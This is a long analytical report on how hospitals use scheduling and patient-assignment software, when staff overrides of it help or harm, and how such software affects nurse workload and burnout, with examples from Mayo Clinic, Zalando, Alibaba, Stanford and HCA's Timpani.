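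Chan compared two human arrangements and did not study software, but load-balancing software is in much the same position as the triage nurse. It gives the next patient to whoever has the lowest recorded score, so a nurse who is slow to record a discharge or quick to raise a patient's score may avoid an admission. Colleagues on the ward could notice this when the software could not, which is a reason to let them take part in assignments even if every nurse calculates less accurately than the software.

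#### Taking turns at the Mayo Clinic

A Mayo Clinic emergency department in Arizona got faster by using a computer to assign patients to doctors, according to *Emergency Department Rotational Patient Assignment* (Traub, Stewart and colleagues, 2015). Previously, the charge nurse put patients' charts in a rack in the order they should be seen, and doctors picked up charts when they chose. From June 2012, the computer assigned every patient to a doctor 60 seconds after registration.

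The program assigned three patients in a row to each doctor coming on shift, then added the doctor to a rotation. Doctors received no new patients in the last 90 minutes of a shift or after reaching 16 patients in nine hours. The program assigned patients without regard to how sick they were.

| | Doctors chose (last year) | Computer assigned (first year) |
|---|---|---|
| Visits analysed | 23,514 | 24,112 |
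| Median length of stay | 232 minutes | 207 minutes |
| Median wait for a doctor | 39 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Left before seeing a doctor | 0.73% | 0.36% |
| Complaints per 1,000 visits | 9.0 | 5.4 |

Some of this improvement probably had other causes. In the second year, the department had more staff per patient, and median hospital occupancy fell from 92% to 83%. After adjusting for such differences, Traub and colleagues still found that stays were 8% shorter overall, but they found no clear change for admitted patients. The shorter wait may partly reflect record-keeping, because doctors had a new reason to claim patients on the electronic board before seeing them.

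This result is compatible with Chan's, although the two seem to conflict. A rotation takes almost no account of how busy a doctor looks, so it works like the coin toss in Chan's model and offers little reward for foot-dragging. Traub and colleagues attribute their result to the speed of the decision, because every patient had a doctor at once and nurses knew whom to ask. The program had less information about the patients than the doctors did, so its assignments may have been no better than the doctors' own choices. A later comparison, *Physician in Triage Versus Rotational Patient Assignment* (Traub, Bartley and colleagues, 2016), found no significant differences in outcomes between the rotation and placing a doctor in triage.

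The Mayo doctors could override the computer by trading patients, and the department encouraged trades that would make care safer. Trades were reportedly rare, but nobody counted them or checked whether they helped. The doctors, who called the system "mercilessly fair", thought it was fair over time but complained about particular days, when one of them might get several very sick patients in a row.

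Faster work can also mean more work for each person. In *Resident Productivity in the Emergency Department After Implementation of an Automated Patient Assignment System*, Rosenow, Aguirre and colleagues report that trainee doctors at another emergency department saw an average of 6.52 patients per shift after it introduced automated assignment, up from 4.46. This 46% rise in productivity meant about two more patients for each trainee in an eight-and-a-half-hour shift. Rosenow and colleagues call for further research on how such systems affect training.

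### Adding people's knowledge to a forecast

Reviewers can supply information that an automated estimate leaves out, as well as accept or replace the estimate. Operating theatres are a good place to try this, as staff there have long estimated how much time each operation will need. In 2023, Duke Health's *Algorithm Improves Accuracy of Scheduling Surgeries* reported that machine-learning models predicted this 13% more accurately than human schedulers. But a surgeon who is less accurate on average may still know something about a particular patient that is not in the data. *Is Expert Input Valuable?* (Ibrahim and Kim, 2019) used a hospital's records to examine whether and how such models should include doctors' estimates.

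*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) compares asking a doctor for a complete forecast with asking how much the algorithm should adjust its own forecast to account for what only the doctor knows.

Suppose a model predicts that an operation will take 120 minutes, but the surgeon knows that the patient has scar tissue from an operation abroad, which will add 20 minutes. If asked for a complete forecast, the surgeon will start from their own estimate of how long this operation usually takes, which might be 105 minutes on one day and 135 on another. The forecast will then be 125 or 155 minutes, and nobody can separate the effect of the scar tissue from that of the surgeon's mood. If asked only how many minutes to add to the model's prediction, the surgeon will answer 20 on both days, making the forecast 140 minutes.

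Ibrahim, Kim and Tong prove that the second question gives better predictions when people's judgement varies at random. The advantage disappears for someone who is perfectly consistent, and it shrinks if people also judge their private information inconsistently, for instance if the surgeon estimates that the scar tissue will add 5 minutes one day and 40 the next. Their experiments supported this, but the participants were students and online workers who were not responsible for patients.

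On a ward, the equivalent would be to ask the charge nurse how much work a score leaves out, then have the software divide the patients again, as with the confused patient in the earlier six-patient example.

Without a question like this, people may average their own prediction with the algorithm's. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* hypothesizes that people tend to do this, giving each prediction the same weight every time, whether or not they know anything useful. Suppose a surgeon always goes halfway. For a routine operation that the model correctly puts at 120 minutes, the surgeon's guess of 150 moves the forecast to 135, which makes it worse. For an operation that the model also puts at 120 minutes, but that will take 180 because of a complication the model has no data on, the surgeon's correct estimate moves the forecast only to 150, which is still 30 minutes short.

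### Overrides in shops and warehouses

Companies outside healthcare have run experiments that randomized whether a person's override took effect, which would be difficult to do in a hospital. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes one at a car parts retailer whose merchants could overrule a data-driven tool. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. Merchants did worse than the tool on products with mature or declining sales but better on those whose sales were still growing.

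A likely reason is that a tool has a long sales history for an old part and little for a new one, while a merchant may have heard from garages that a new part is selling. The hospital equivalent of a growing product might be a ward that has just started taking a new kind of patient. The charge nurse's judgement would be most valuable there in the first months, when there are few records of such patients.

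Reviewers may also change a plan because they can't carry it out. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied packers in the warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba. An algorithm told the packers which box to use and how to arrange the goods in it, and they departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages. Imdahl, summarising the study in slides, says that about three-quarters of these changes were to a larger box and that packing took 50% longer.

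Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons why packers deviate from the algorithm's instructions. In an "information deviation", the packer knows something the algorithm doesn't and has a better solution. In a "complexity deviation", the packer is unwilling or unable to follow the instructions exactly, for example because the goods fit in a smaller box only if each is placed at the right angle. A manager who saw only a list of overrides could easily mistake a complexity deviation for stubbornness.

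The researchers used machine learning to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, then adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance instead of forbidding the changes. In a randomised trial, the rate of switching to larger boxes for the targeted packages fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and their average packing time fell by 4.5%. A hospital could learn from overrides in the same way. If charge nurses keep separating two patients whom the software assigns to one nurse, the patients' rooms may be too far apart, in which case the model should account for walking distance.

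#### Blocking some overrides and keeping others

The most informative trials took place at Zalando, a European online fashion company. Software sets most of its prices, and category managers can override them with larger discounts. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments there. Several of the researchers worked for the company.

The managers know the fashion business and may notice a trend before it shows up in sales. But the average category contains about 39,000 products, and a manager sets the same discount for a product in every country, whereas the algorithm can set a different one in each.

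The first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries. For a randomly chosen group of products, the researchers blocked the overrides that a company measure predicted would do relatively badly. Profits rose, and they rose most where the measure had predicted the worst results.

The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked every override in the treatment group. Revenue fell, and profits did not change significantly. Overrides that the measure had predicted would do well increased profits. Blocking those with poor predictions seemed to help again, but this trial had fewer such products, so the effect could have been due to chance.

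At Zalando, accepting some overrides and rejecting others would have worked better than allowing them all or banning them. This is good evidence for selective review, but retailers can judge overrides more easily than hospitals can. Zalando could compare the predicted profit of two prices and later look at the sales. Hospitals have no such agreed measure, and workload scores would be a poor substitute, since in the six-patient example they made a good correction look like a mistake.

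Warehouse staffing software has drawn complaints that hospital staff would recognize. According to *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, some Amazon managers bypassed a system that recommended staffing cuts after a brief slowdown in packages. Others said that it pulled workers away from urgent areas. These are the managers' own accounts and don't show whether bypassing the system gave better results, but they describe the kind of local information that could justify an override.

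Average results also understate the value of a person who stops a rare disaster. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Believing in Analytics* describes a textbook that automatic pricing raised to $23 million, and an error that listed thousands of products for a penny and cost many small sellers up to £100,000. Anyone who glanced at those prices would have stopped them. A roster that leaves an intensive care unit unstaffed on Christmas Eve is just as easy to spot, and catching one could outweigh many slightly worse weekend assignments.

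### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

The charge nurse in the opening example missed four mistakes. Automation bias is a common cause of missed mistakes. A charge nurse who watched a patient climb out of bed twice that morning may still approve the assignment because the screen shows equal loads. Or the nurse may fail to look for problems because the software has not raised an alert.

More accurate software can lead people to review its decisions less carefully. If the software is right 99 times out of 100, a nurse who approves 30 assignments a week will come across a mistake about once every three or four weeks. Nearly every careful check finds nothing, and patients are waiting, so it is reasonable for the nurse to check less carefully, but this makes the occasional mistake easier to miss.

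The charge nurse may have spoiled the nine good assignments because of the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, which often follows a visible error. In experiments from 2015, which Huelden and colleagues cite, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even if they had also watched it beat a human forecaster. People forgave the same mistakes more readily when a person made them.

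If the software assigns a new graduate a patient who suddenly gets worse, and word spreads, charge nurses might spend the next month moving patients from new graduates to experienced nurses, even when there is no need. This adds to the experienced nurses' workload. If one of them then misses something, nobody connects it to the override, because nobody knows how the original assignment would have turned out.

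The same reviewer can rely on the software too much at some times and too little at others, for example by deferring to it at 7 a.m. when six admissions are waiting and distrusting it the week after an incident. The direction of the error also varies with the setting. In Green's review, police officers accepted too much of the software's advice, while judges rejected too much of it.

The override rate alone is a poor measure of the quality of review. If charge nurses change 2% of assignments, the software may be excellent, or the nurses may be clicking "approve" without reading. If the rate falls during the first year, nurses may have learned when the software is right, or they may have stopped checking. To find out which, a hospital has to examine a sample of the assignments nurses accepted as well as the ones they changed.

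### The Stanford vaccine list

An obvious error can get through even when people are involved at every stage. In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California used an algorithm to decide which of its staff would get its first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. ProPublica reported that month that only seven of the more than 1,300 residents (doctors in training) were on the list. Many residents were treating COVID-19 patients, while some doctors on the list were working from home.

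The algorithm was a formula that added up points and used no machine learning. Older people and those working in parts of the hospital with more infections scored higher. Residents are mostly young, and because they move between departments, they had no fixed location to enter into the formula. A Stanford official told protesters that ethicists and infectious disease experts had worked on the algorithm for weeks.

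Residents said the hospital's leaders had learned of the problem on the Tuesday and decided not to revise the list. On Friday, December 18, the residents protested, and Stanford apologised and promised to change the plan.

A reviewer who read the list name by name might not have noticed that people were missing, since everyone on it worked for the hospital and had some claim to a dose. Counting the doses by occupation would have revealed the omission in minutes. At Zalando, by contrast, a second group of managers approves discounts in batches of up to thousands of products and checks only whether the overall level of discounts is acceptable, so they would miss a bad price on an individual product.

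Hospital schedules need checks on both individual assignments and patterns over time. A charge nurse can see that one patient is with the wrong nurse today, but someone has to count the night shifts across three months of rosters to notice that the same four people keep getting them.

If the residents' account is right, automation bias does not explain what happened after Tuesday, because the leaders had been warned and went ahead anyway. A more attentive reviewer would not have solved the problem, because the people who could see the error most clearly were those left off the list, and they had no authority to correct it until they embarrassed the hospital in public.

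### When an override is likely to help

An override is most likely to help when the reviewer knows something relevant that the software doesn't. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when they weren't. Few of the tasks resembled running a ward, but the pattern matches the first table in this section, in which the same reviewer helps more when the software is worse.

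A hospital can test whether its charge nurses have useful information that the software lacks. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur et al., 2024) suggests checking whether experts can tell apart cases that look the same to an algorithm. For example, a hospital could ask charge nurses which of the patients with a workload score of 2 will need the most care, then have observers time the care each of those patients gets. If the nurses' answers predict the observed times, they are using information that the score lacks. If they don't, overriding the software for those patients is guesswork. Nurses may be good at spotting confusion but poor at predicting discharges, in which case the hospital should follow their judgement only on confusion.

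The reviewer's knowledge must also be relevant to the decision. A charge nurse on the ward knows which patients are unsettled this morning, but may be no better than the software at predicting how many patients will arrive on Sunday. The case for overrides is therefore stronger for patient assignment than for a forecast several weeks ahead, unless the reviewer knows of something specific, such as a ward closure or a local festival.

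Reviewers need to know how their changes turned out. Reordering scans slowed radiologists less as they gained experience, which suggests that people can learn to use discretion, but a charge nurse who moves a patient can't see how the shift would have gone otherwise. At a minimum, the hospital could record the reason for each override and ask at the end of the shift whether the nurses involved had coped. It could also ask experienced nurses to judge a sample of past assignments without telling them which were made by the software and which by a colleague. Charge nurses will be honest about their reasons only if the record can't be used to penalise them.

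Reviewing fewer decisions can do more good than reviewing all of them. Suppose that 15 of the 100 assignments in the opening example are unusual, and that 5 of the 10 mistakes are among them. If the same charge nurse reviewed only those 15, the nurse would fix 3 mistakes and spoil 1 of the 10 good assignments. The number of mistakes would fall from 10 to 8 instead of rising to 13, and the review would take 15 minutes instead of 100.

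The value of the review then depends on how the hospital picks the 15 assignments. Software can flag a nurse whose load is over a limit, or a new graduate assigned a very sick patient, because it has that information. It can't flag a change that nobody has entered, so a charge nurse also needs a quick way to reopen any other assignment.

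## Whether staff can overrule scheduling software in practice

A charge nurse who spots the software's wrong decisions can help only if someone at the hospital can change them. Much of the public evidence comes from a dispute over Timpani, a scheduling tool that HCA Healthcare, the largest American hospital chain, built with the data company Palantir. HCA says nurse leaders at its hospitals can change Timpani's schedules, but some of its nurses say they can't find anyone who changes them.

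### How Timpani makes a schedule

HCA and Palantir began working together in January 2023, and two HCA managers described their scheduling system, Timpani, at a Palantir event that June. According to Becker's Hospital Review, each nurse has a profile listing the roles they can fill and the shifts they prefer. Timpani combines these profiles with a forecast of patient numbers to generate a schedule, which a manager reviews. The HCA managers said the system had cut the time spent making schedules from between 10 and 20 hours a month to one hour.

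HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025) adds that Timpani takes in scheduling rules and runs through millions of possible schedules. It looks for a suitable mix of experience and licences on each shift, which nurses had told the developers to prioritise. The system plans 30 days ahead. Nurses see their shifts in a phone app, where they can enter preferences, ask for changes, swap shifts and pick up extra ones.

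Formally, a person must approve each schedule. When staff at an HCA hospital in Tennessee worried about machine errors, Chesaney Leach, the director of its medical and surgical services, promised to review the schedules herself. A nurse coordinator in the hospital's newborn intensive care unit uses Timpani to make her team's schedule and finds it easy to adjust. Both accounts come from their employer's own magazine, but they show that at least one hospital had local staff working on its schedules.

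Timpani started at nine sites in 2023. By April 2025 about 7,000 people used it every day, and HCA told El Financiero in November 2026 that more than 130 of its hospitals had it. An arrangement that worked with a few enthusiastic managers may not have lasted as more hospitals adopted the software.

### What HCA's nurses describe

The most detailed complaints come from the 16 union nurses in six states who took part in Wells and Park's eight focus groups between April and June 2026. According to El Financiero, nurses said Timpani had made them work six shifts in a row and failed to account for their requests for days off. In one case, it left an intensive care shift severely short of staff.

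A psychiatric nurse in Missouri, whom Wells and Park call "Luke", said that nobody at his facility could change a schedule. He said that a team in Nashville, where HCA has its headquarters, controlled the scheduling, and that staff could contact it only through the Timpani app.

The nurses' union National Nurses United had already made a similar claim in *Union nurses to protest Palantir and HCA collaboration at Frist Gala* (2026), saying that Timpani took staffing decisions away from local managers and gave them to a central office in Nashville. By October, the complaints had reached the trade press, where Twenter (2026) reported ignored shift preferences and staffing concerns at multiple locations in *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool*.

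On December 2, 2026, HCA nurses protested outside Palantir's office in Tampa. Their union said its survey of 256 nurses who use Timpani showed that the software made shifts more likely to be understaffed or have the wrong mix of skills. Amanda Hollingshead, a protester who works in an emergency department in Sarasota, told WUSF that her department began its shifts with fewer staff after Timpani arrived. She said the software then created partial shifts for agency nurses at times when the department didn't need them, and left gaps at the busiest hours. According to Hollingshead, patients waited longer for tests and medication as a result, and nurses objected often.

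HCA says that nurse leaders can change schedules when patients' needs require it, and that staff get 98% of their shift preferences across millions of shifts a year. It also says that its own clinical and nursing leaders led the design, while Palantir supplied a development platform and engineers. Palantir did not comment on the Tampa protest, but it has called the union's claims baseless and said that its software helps hospitals run better, gets patients into beds sooner and prevents deaths.

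### What these accounts can establish

Wells and Park can't tell how common these experiences are or whether for-profit, non-profit and public hospitals differ. El Financiero doesn't report how many of the 16 used Timpani. The nurses appear under pseudonyms, which protects them from their employer but prevents anyone from checking their stories against the schedules.

The union survey covers more people but in less detail. WUSF's report on it includes no percentages and no account of how the union chose the 256 nurses. Those nurses are about 2.5% of the roughly 10,000 HCA nurses the union represents, and HCA employs about 100,000 nurses in all. The union also has something to gain. According to WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app*, contract talks were just starting at 18 of the 20 HCA facilities where it represents nurses.

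The nurses may still be right. They know when a shift is short of staff, but it is much harder to know from the ward whether the software caused the shortage. HCA could have lowered its staffing targets at the same time, and a manager with a spreadsheet would then have produced short shifts too. The title of the union's 13-page report, *Programmed to Understaff*, which Targeted News Service listed on December 4, implies that the understaffing was deliberate. A bad forecast could leave the same gaps in a schedule, but would need a different remedy.

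HCA has far better data than its critics but has not published the data behind its 98% figure. In 2025 the company used the figure for the share of requests for days off that Timpani met, and in 2026 for the share of shift preferences it met. It isn't clear whether either version counts requests that a manager turned down before the software ran, or days off that were removed after the schedule came out.

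The nurses' complaints could be true even if the figure is exactly right. If HCA's nurses enter a million preferences a year, a 2% failure rate means 20,000 refusals. A schedule can also meet every request and still be exhausting. Suppose a nurse is contracted for three shifts a week, with weeks running from Sunday to Saturday. The software could assign Thursday, Friday and Saturday of one week, then Sunday, Monday and Tuesday of the next. The nurse would work six days in a row without exceeding three shifts in either week or losing a requested day off. Only a rule limiting consecutive shifts, or a person who notices the pattern, would prevent this.

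The dispute over who can override the schedule should be easier to settle than the one over staffing, since it concerns permissions in a computer system. Luke may not know that a manager in his building has permission to change the schedule. Both accounts could also be true, because HCA's wording covers changes that patients need, which may not include changes for a nurse who is tired or has a family commitment. But if nurses at a facility believe that nobody there can change a schedule, they have little reason to ask, so the permission doesn't help them.

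### What gets in the way of an override

Some obstacles to overruling the software are unrelated to HCA. In the August 2026 survey of 202 nurses by Black Book Research, a market research firm, 59% used staffing or acuity algorithms. With a sample that small, each percentage could be off by about seven points even if the firm had picked nurses at random. The questions also covered other tools, such as risk alerts and software that drafts notes, so the answers reflect nurses' experience with AI in general, not just with scheduling software.

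HCA reports that managers spend one hour a month on scheduling instead of 10 to 20, and that hour has to cover both making and reviewing the schedule. The hypothetical 24-bed unit described earlier has 84 nurse shifts a week, or about 364 a month. If its manager spent the full hour on review, that would allow about ten seconds per shift, or about two minutes for each of the unit's 28 nurses.

A manager can see in two minutes that someone has six shifts in a row. Fixing it takes longer, because the manager has to find a colleague who is qualified, rested and willing, without leaving another shift short. Hartford's developers had to build tools for this after finding that managers couldn't realistically do it by hand. A hospital that wants real review should therefore plan for the schedule to take three or four hours in some months, and not treat those months as a failure of the software.

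In a 2024 National Nurses United survey, 40% of nurses whose employers use automated predictions of patients' outcomes, complications and discharge needs said they could not modify the scores to reflect their own judgement (Advisory Board, 2024). The union published the results while calling for an immediate pause on AI in healthcare, so its members may not be typical. The question was about predictions for patients rather than schedules, but if a staffing decision relies on a prediction that nurses can't change, they can't correct that decision either.

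Charge nurses have more say at UCSF Health's infusion centres in San Francisco, where patients receive drugs through a drip. According to TechTarget's *Using AI to balance nursing workloads in infusion centers*, the charge nurse can ask the software to assign the whole day's patients or only to suggest a nurse for the next one. The charge nurse, who can see the room, can then accept or reject the suggestion.

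That arrangement works for patient assignment because the charge nurse already has everything needed to choose differently. A schedule is harder to change. If the only people who can approve an extra nurse are in another city, the charge nurse needs a quick way to reach them. An app message may be enough for a holiday next month, but not when an intensive care unit will be two nurses short at seven o'clock.

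Paperwork can discourage nurses from overruling the software. In the Black Book survey, 57% of nurses said they had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, and 58% said they spent more time explaining their decisions to managers or to quality, IT and compliance staff. If accepting a proposed assignment took five seconds and rejecting it took five minutes, mostly to fill in a form, a charge nurse who wanted to change six assignments in a shift would lose half an hour. The nurse would probably change the two worst and leave the other four.

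Hospitals need explanations to learn from overrides, but they could make the override form much shorter. A charge nurse could tap one of a few common reasons, such as "patient confused" or "nurse too inexperienced", and the hospital could later ask for a fuller account of a small sample of overrides. It could also occasionally ask for a reason when the nurse accepts a proposal, so that accepting is not always quicker.

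**Budget targets.** Many hospitals judge a unit by its nursing hours per patient per day. With 24 patients and six nurses on each of two 12-hour shifts, the imaginary unit uses 144 hours, or 6 per patient. If the manager overrides the software and adds a nurse to one shift, the figure rises to 6.5, 8% over target. The manager's monthly report will include this overrun, but there will be no record of any patient fall that the extra nurse prevented.

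The pressure is worse if the hospital takes its target from the software. Any shift the manager adds beyond that target then counts as overspending, even on a day when the forecast was plainly too low. In the Black Book survey, 71% of nurses thought their leaders put return on investment, throughput and adoption of AI ahead of its effect on nurses. This is only the nurses' impression, but a manager who shares it will hesitate to add a shift. A hospital could remove some of the pressure by judging managers' staffing against the number of patients who actually came instead of the number the software predicted.

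About half of the nurses (51%) said managers used data from AI systems in performance reviews or coaching, and 65% felt watched or tracked by at least one system. The 62% who did not report feeling safe overriding AI may include people who were unsure or had never tried.

TechTarget reports that 52% of the nurses surveyed said they had changed the timing of their records or the order in which they gave care to avoid being flagged, 49% said they used workarounds to reduce alerts, and 33% said they were less willing to report a near miss. Workarounds make overrides much harder to study. If two nurses quietly trade patients because rejecting an assignment would count against them, the hospital's records will show that staff accepted the software's plan, and managers will see a low override rate and conclude that the plan was good.

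The same survey suggests why a fair manager might still misjudge a nurse. Of respondents, 59% said that individual measures left out teamwork, and 56% said that managers treated AI output as objective even when it lacked context. A charge nurse who spends an hour helping a new colleague may look slow, and may also look uncooperative if helping meant moving a patient.

Marissa Lee, president of the National Nurses Organizing Committee, the union affiliate that represents nurses at HCA, has accused Timpani of "incorrectly disciplining nurses", though WGCU's report of the accusation gives no example. In 2025, Ben Spears, who leads the tool's development for HCA, said that Timpani could help identify outstanding colleagues, including those who pick up extra shifts or help other units. Such work often goes unnoticed, but a nurse who turns down extra shifts to look after a parent will come lower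 in any ranking based on extra shifts, and HCA would need to make sure that nobody held the ranking against them.

### Nursing apps and the missing manager

Gig-nursing apps remove the local manager from scheduling almost entirely. Hospitals and nursing homes post open shifts on apps such as ShiftKey and Clipboard Health, and an algorithm matches the shifts with qualified nurses and nursing aides. Proof News' *Nurses Bid for Shifts on AI-Powered Gig Apps* describes how nurses bid for shifts on some apps.

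These nurses have more control than HCA's nurses in one way, because they choose each shift and nobody can assign them six in a row. A nurse with an unpredictable family life may reasonably prefer this to asking a manager for every Tuesday off.

But nurses who can choose their shifts may still have no say over the terms. AI Now Institute's *Nurses Sound Alarm as Uber for Nursing Apps Push to Deregulate Healthcare* (2026) warns that the apps could leave nurses with less pay, fewer protections and less control over their shifts, and highlights AI-driven pricing and performance surveillance. Suppose an app offers a night shift at a low rate. A nurse can decline it, and someone who needs the money more will take it. If the app then shows the first nurse fewer shifts, there is no head of department who knows that the nurse is reliable and can correct the problem.

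When an app fills shifts in place of a unit manager, the hospital also loses the manager's knowledge of the staff, such as which two newcomers should not work the same night. An app can check a nurse's licence, but it may have no information about how that nurse copes on a ward with several confused patients. The charge nurse finds out when the nurse arrives, and by then can only choose how to divide the patients.

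Gig-nursing companies have grown large enough to influence the rules they work under. The ten most prominent have together raised about $1.4 billion, and Proof News reports that gig-nursing companies have lobbied in at least 17 state legislatures since 2022. Interviewed for *AI, Gig Work, and the Future of Nursing* (Rodrigo and Hendrix, 2026), Wells treats hospital scheduling algorithms and app-based work as parts of the same change in nursing. Hollingshead's account offers some support for this, since the hospital's software cut work into partial shifts for agency staff. However, HCA still employs managers who could overrule its software if it gave them the time and permission, whereas a gig-app company would have to create that role.

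### Records that would show whether review is nominal

A hospital could use records that scheduling software can easily keep to check whether its own staff actually review schedules. The simplest is a list of who can change a schedule at each site and how often each person has done so. If a manager has permission but has changed nothing in a year, someone should ask why. The time between opening a draft and approving it is also informative, because no one can review a month of shifts for 28 nurses in 40 seconds.

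To interpret its override rate, the hospital also needs to know how many changes staff wanted. The table compares two imaginary hospitals.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts scheduled | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Changes staff asked for | 25 | 200 |
| Changes made | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Requests granted | 80% | 10% |

Both hospitals could truthfully report that people changed 2% of the software's decisions, but at Hospital B, nine in ten requests led to no change. Its staff may have made unreasonable requests, so the record should include the reason for each request and each refusal. A manager can check a reason such as "no qualified replacement", and if it appears every weekend, the hospital knows it needs to hire. "System would not allow it" suggests that nobody reviewed the request.

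Unanswered messages should count as refusals. If a central office reverses a local manager's change, that should also count as a refusal, because otherwise the record would include an override that had no effect on the shift.

Hospitals should also record whose requests were refused. Suppose each of the 28 nurses on the imaginary unit asks for four days off a month, and the software grants 98% of these requests. That leaves about 27 refusals a year. If they are spread evenly, each nurse is refused about one day off, which most people would accept. If they all go to the same three nurses, each is refused nine days, almost one request in five, even though the unit's approval rate is still 98%. Breaking down the refusals by seniority, contract and shift would show whether newcomers and part-time staff receive most of them.

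A hospital can also look at what happened after a request was refused. If nurses often call in sick on days they had asked to have off, the refusals are not giving the hospital the staff it expected. If a charge nurse asked for another nurse and didn't get one, the hospital can check whether people on that shift missed their breaks or left care undone. It can also compare overrides on busy and quiet days. Staff should need more changes on busy days, so fewer overrides on those days would suggest that they had no time to make them.

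A hospital could test its reviewers by putting an obvious mistake into a draft schedule, such as a night with nobody qualified to run the unit, and seeing whether anyone caught it. A second check would have to correct the mistake before the schedule reached staff, and reviewers should know about such tests.

All of these records leave out nurses who have stopped asking for schedule changes. To find them, a hospital could have someone outside its management ask staff anonymously who can change their schedule and whether they have tried to get it changed. It could then compare the answers with its list of who has permission to make changes. HCA could do this at Luke's facility in an afternoon. If the list includes a manager whom none of the nurses there would think to call, HCA's and Luke's accounts are both correct, but the nurses still have no working way to overrule the schedule.

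## Whether software that balances workloads causes or prevents burnout

Months or years of bad schedules can lead to burnout in nurses who can't get them changed. Supporters of scheduling software expect it to prevent burnout by sharing work fairly, while critics expect it to cause burnout by leaving too little time for rest. Both are plausible. None of the hospital studies below reports a burnout score, so the evidence comes from sleep, sick leave, satisfaction and staff's sense of control, any of which can change without a change in burnout.

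### How balancing can ease the strain

On a ward without software, the hardest patients may go to the same nurse week after week because the charge nurse trusts that person to cope. A program that keeps a running total of everyone's workload can break this habit. It may also reduce resentment, which matters because burnout includes cynicism about the job as well as exhaustion.

A hospital can use a forecast to move staff to the shifts that need them. Suppose a unit has enough work for five nurses on Sunday and seven on Monday, but always schedules six. Each nurse on Monday then has 17% more work than intended. Scheduling five on Sunday and seven on Monday uses the same 12 nurse shifts without overloading anyone.

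Software can also produce a roster earlier. A nurse who knows next month's shifts can book a dentist, arrange childcare and plan when to sleep before a run of nights. People recover from a hard week if they rest properly afterwards, and an early roster makes that rest easier to arrange.

### How it can add to the strain

On an uneven shift, one nurse may have an easy hour and spend it answering a colleague's call bells, covering a lunch break or showing a new graduate how to set up a pump. Load-balancing software will give that nurse the next admission because their workload score is the lowest. The ward then loses the spare time that lets staff absorb extra work.

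Balancing every shift also rules out some useful uneven assignments. A charge nurse might give an easy assignment to someone whose patient died the day before, and make it up to the others next week. If the software's assignments are final, nurses lose both the easy day and the knowledge that a colleague could arrange one. According to the demand-control model, the same amount of work does more harm when people have less say over it.

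Frequent adjustments also cause problems. If a program keeps reassigning patients to even out the scores, nurses lose touch with patients they know and may start to see patients as tasks. Frequent adjustments to rosters mean late changes, which Hartford's weekly recalculation of staffing would have required.

Someone also has to check the software's work. Social Europe's essay warns that employers may expect more output from workers because AI supposedly makes them more efficient, even if they spend much of their time correcting it. On a ward, the checking would usually fall to the charge nurse. A workload score based only on patients' needs doesn't count this work, so a charge nurse who also has patients could look no busier than before.

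### Equal shares with fewer nurses

Dividing a fixed amount of work evenly is different from using a forecast to cut staff, although the same program can do both. Suppose six nurses have workload scores of 8, 7, 6, 6, 5 and 4, a total of 36. The hospital introduces software that divides the work equally, then decides that five nurses are enough.

| | Before software | Equal shares, six nurses | Equal shares, five nurses |
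|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest load | 8 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Average load | 6 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Gap between heaviest and lightest | 4 | 0 | 0 |

With five nurses, the average nurse has 20% more work, and only the nurse who used to carry 8 points is better off. Yet the hospital could truthfully report that it had eliminated inequality in workload and reduced the heaviest load by 10%. Anyone judging the software needs to know the total number of nursing hours as well as how evenly the work is divided.

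Workloads can also rise without staff cuts. In the study by Rosenow and colleagues, trainee doctors saw almost 50% more patients after their emergency department automated patient assignment. Dividing patients more fairly would not make up for an increase of that size.

### Why nurses need spare time

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, helps to explain why a small staff cut can make a shift much harder. Its simplest model has one server, such as a nurse, and tasks that arrive at random and vary randomly in length. If the nurse is busy for a share ρ of the time, the average wait before the nurse starts a new task is

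wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × average task time

The table gives this wait as a multiple of the average task time. The last column gives it for five nurses who share all their tasks, with whoever is free taking the next one.

| Share of time busy | Free minutes per hour | Wait with one nurse | Wait if tasks take 5 minutes | Wait with five nurses sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 | 4 | 20 minutes | 0.6 |
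| 90% | 6 | 9 | 45 minutes | 1.5 |
| 95% | 3 | 19 | 95 minutes | 3.5 |

A task's average wait more than doubles as the share of the nurse's time that is occupied rises from 80% to 90%, then doubles again by 95%. Tasks that arrive at random sometimes come in bunches, and the nurse can clear the backlog only in the gaps between them, because idle time before a rush can't be saved for later.

In this model, balancing workloads shortens the average wait if the number of nurses stays the same. If one nurse is busy 70% of the time and another 90%, tasks wait 2.3 times the length of an average task for the first nurse and 9 times for the second, or about 6 times overall. If both are busy 80% of the time, the average wait falls to 4 times the length of a task.

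But cutting staff can quickly erase this gain. Six nurses who are each busy 80% of the time do the same amount of work as five who are busy 96% of the time. With five nurses, the average wait rises from 4 times the length of a task to 24 times, or from 20 minutes to two hours for a five-minute task.

Delays are less serious on a real ward than in the model, for several reasons. Nurses answer an alarm before they fetch a blanket, so urgent tasks don't wait their turn. Some work, such as medication rounds, comes at set times. Nurses also hurry, skip breaks and leave some care undone, which shortens the line of tasks but wears out the staff or harms the patients.

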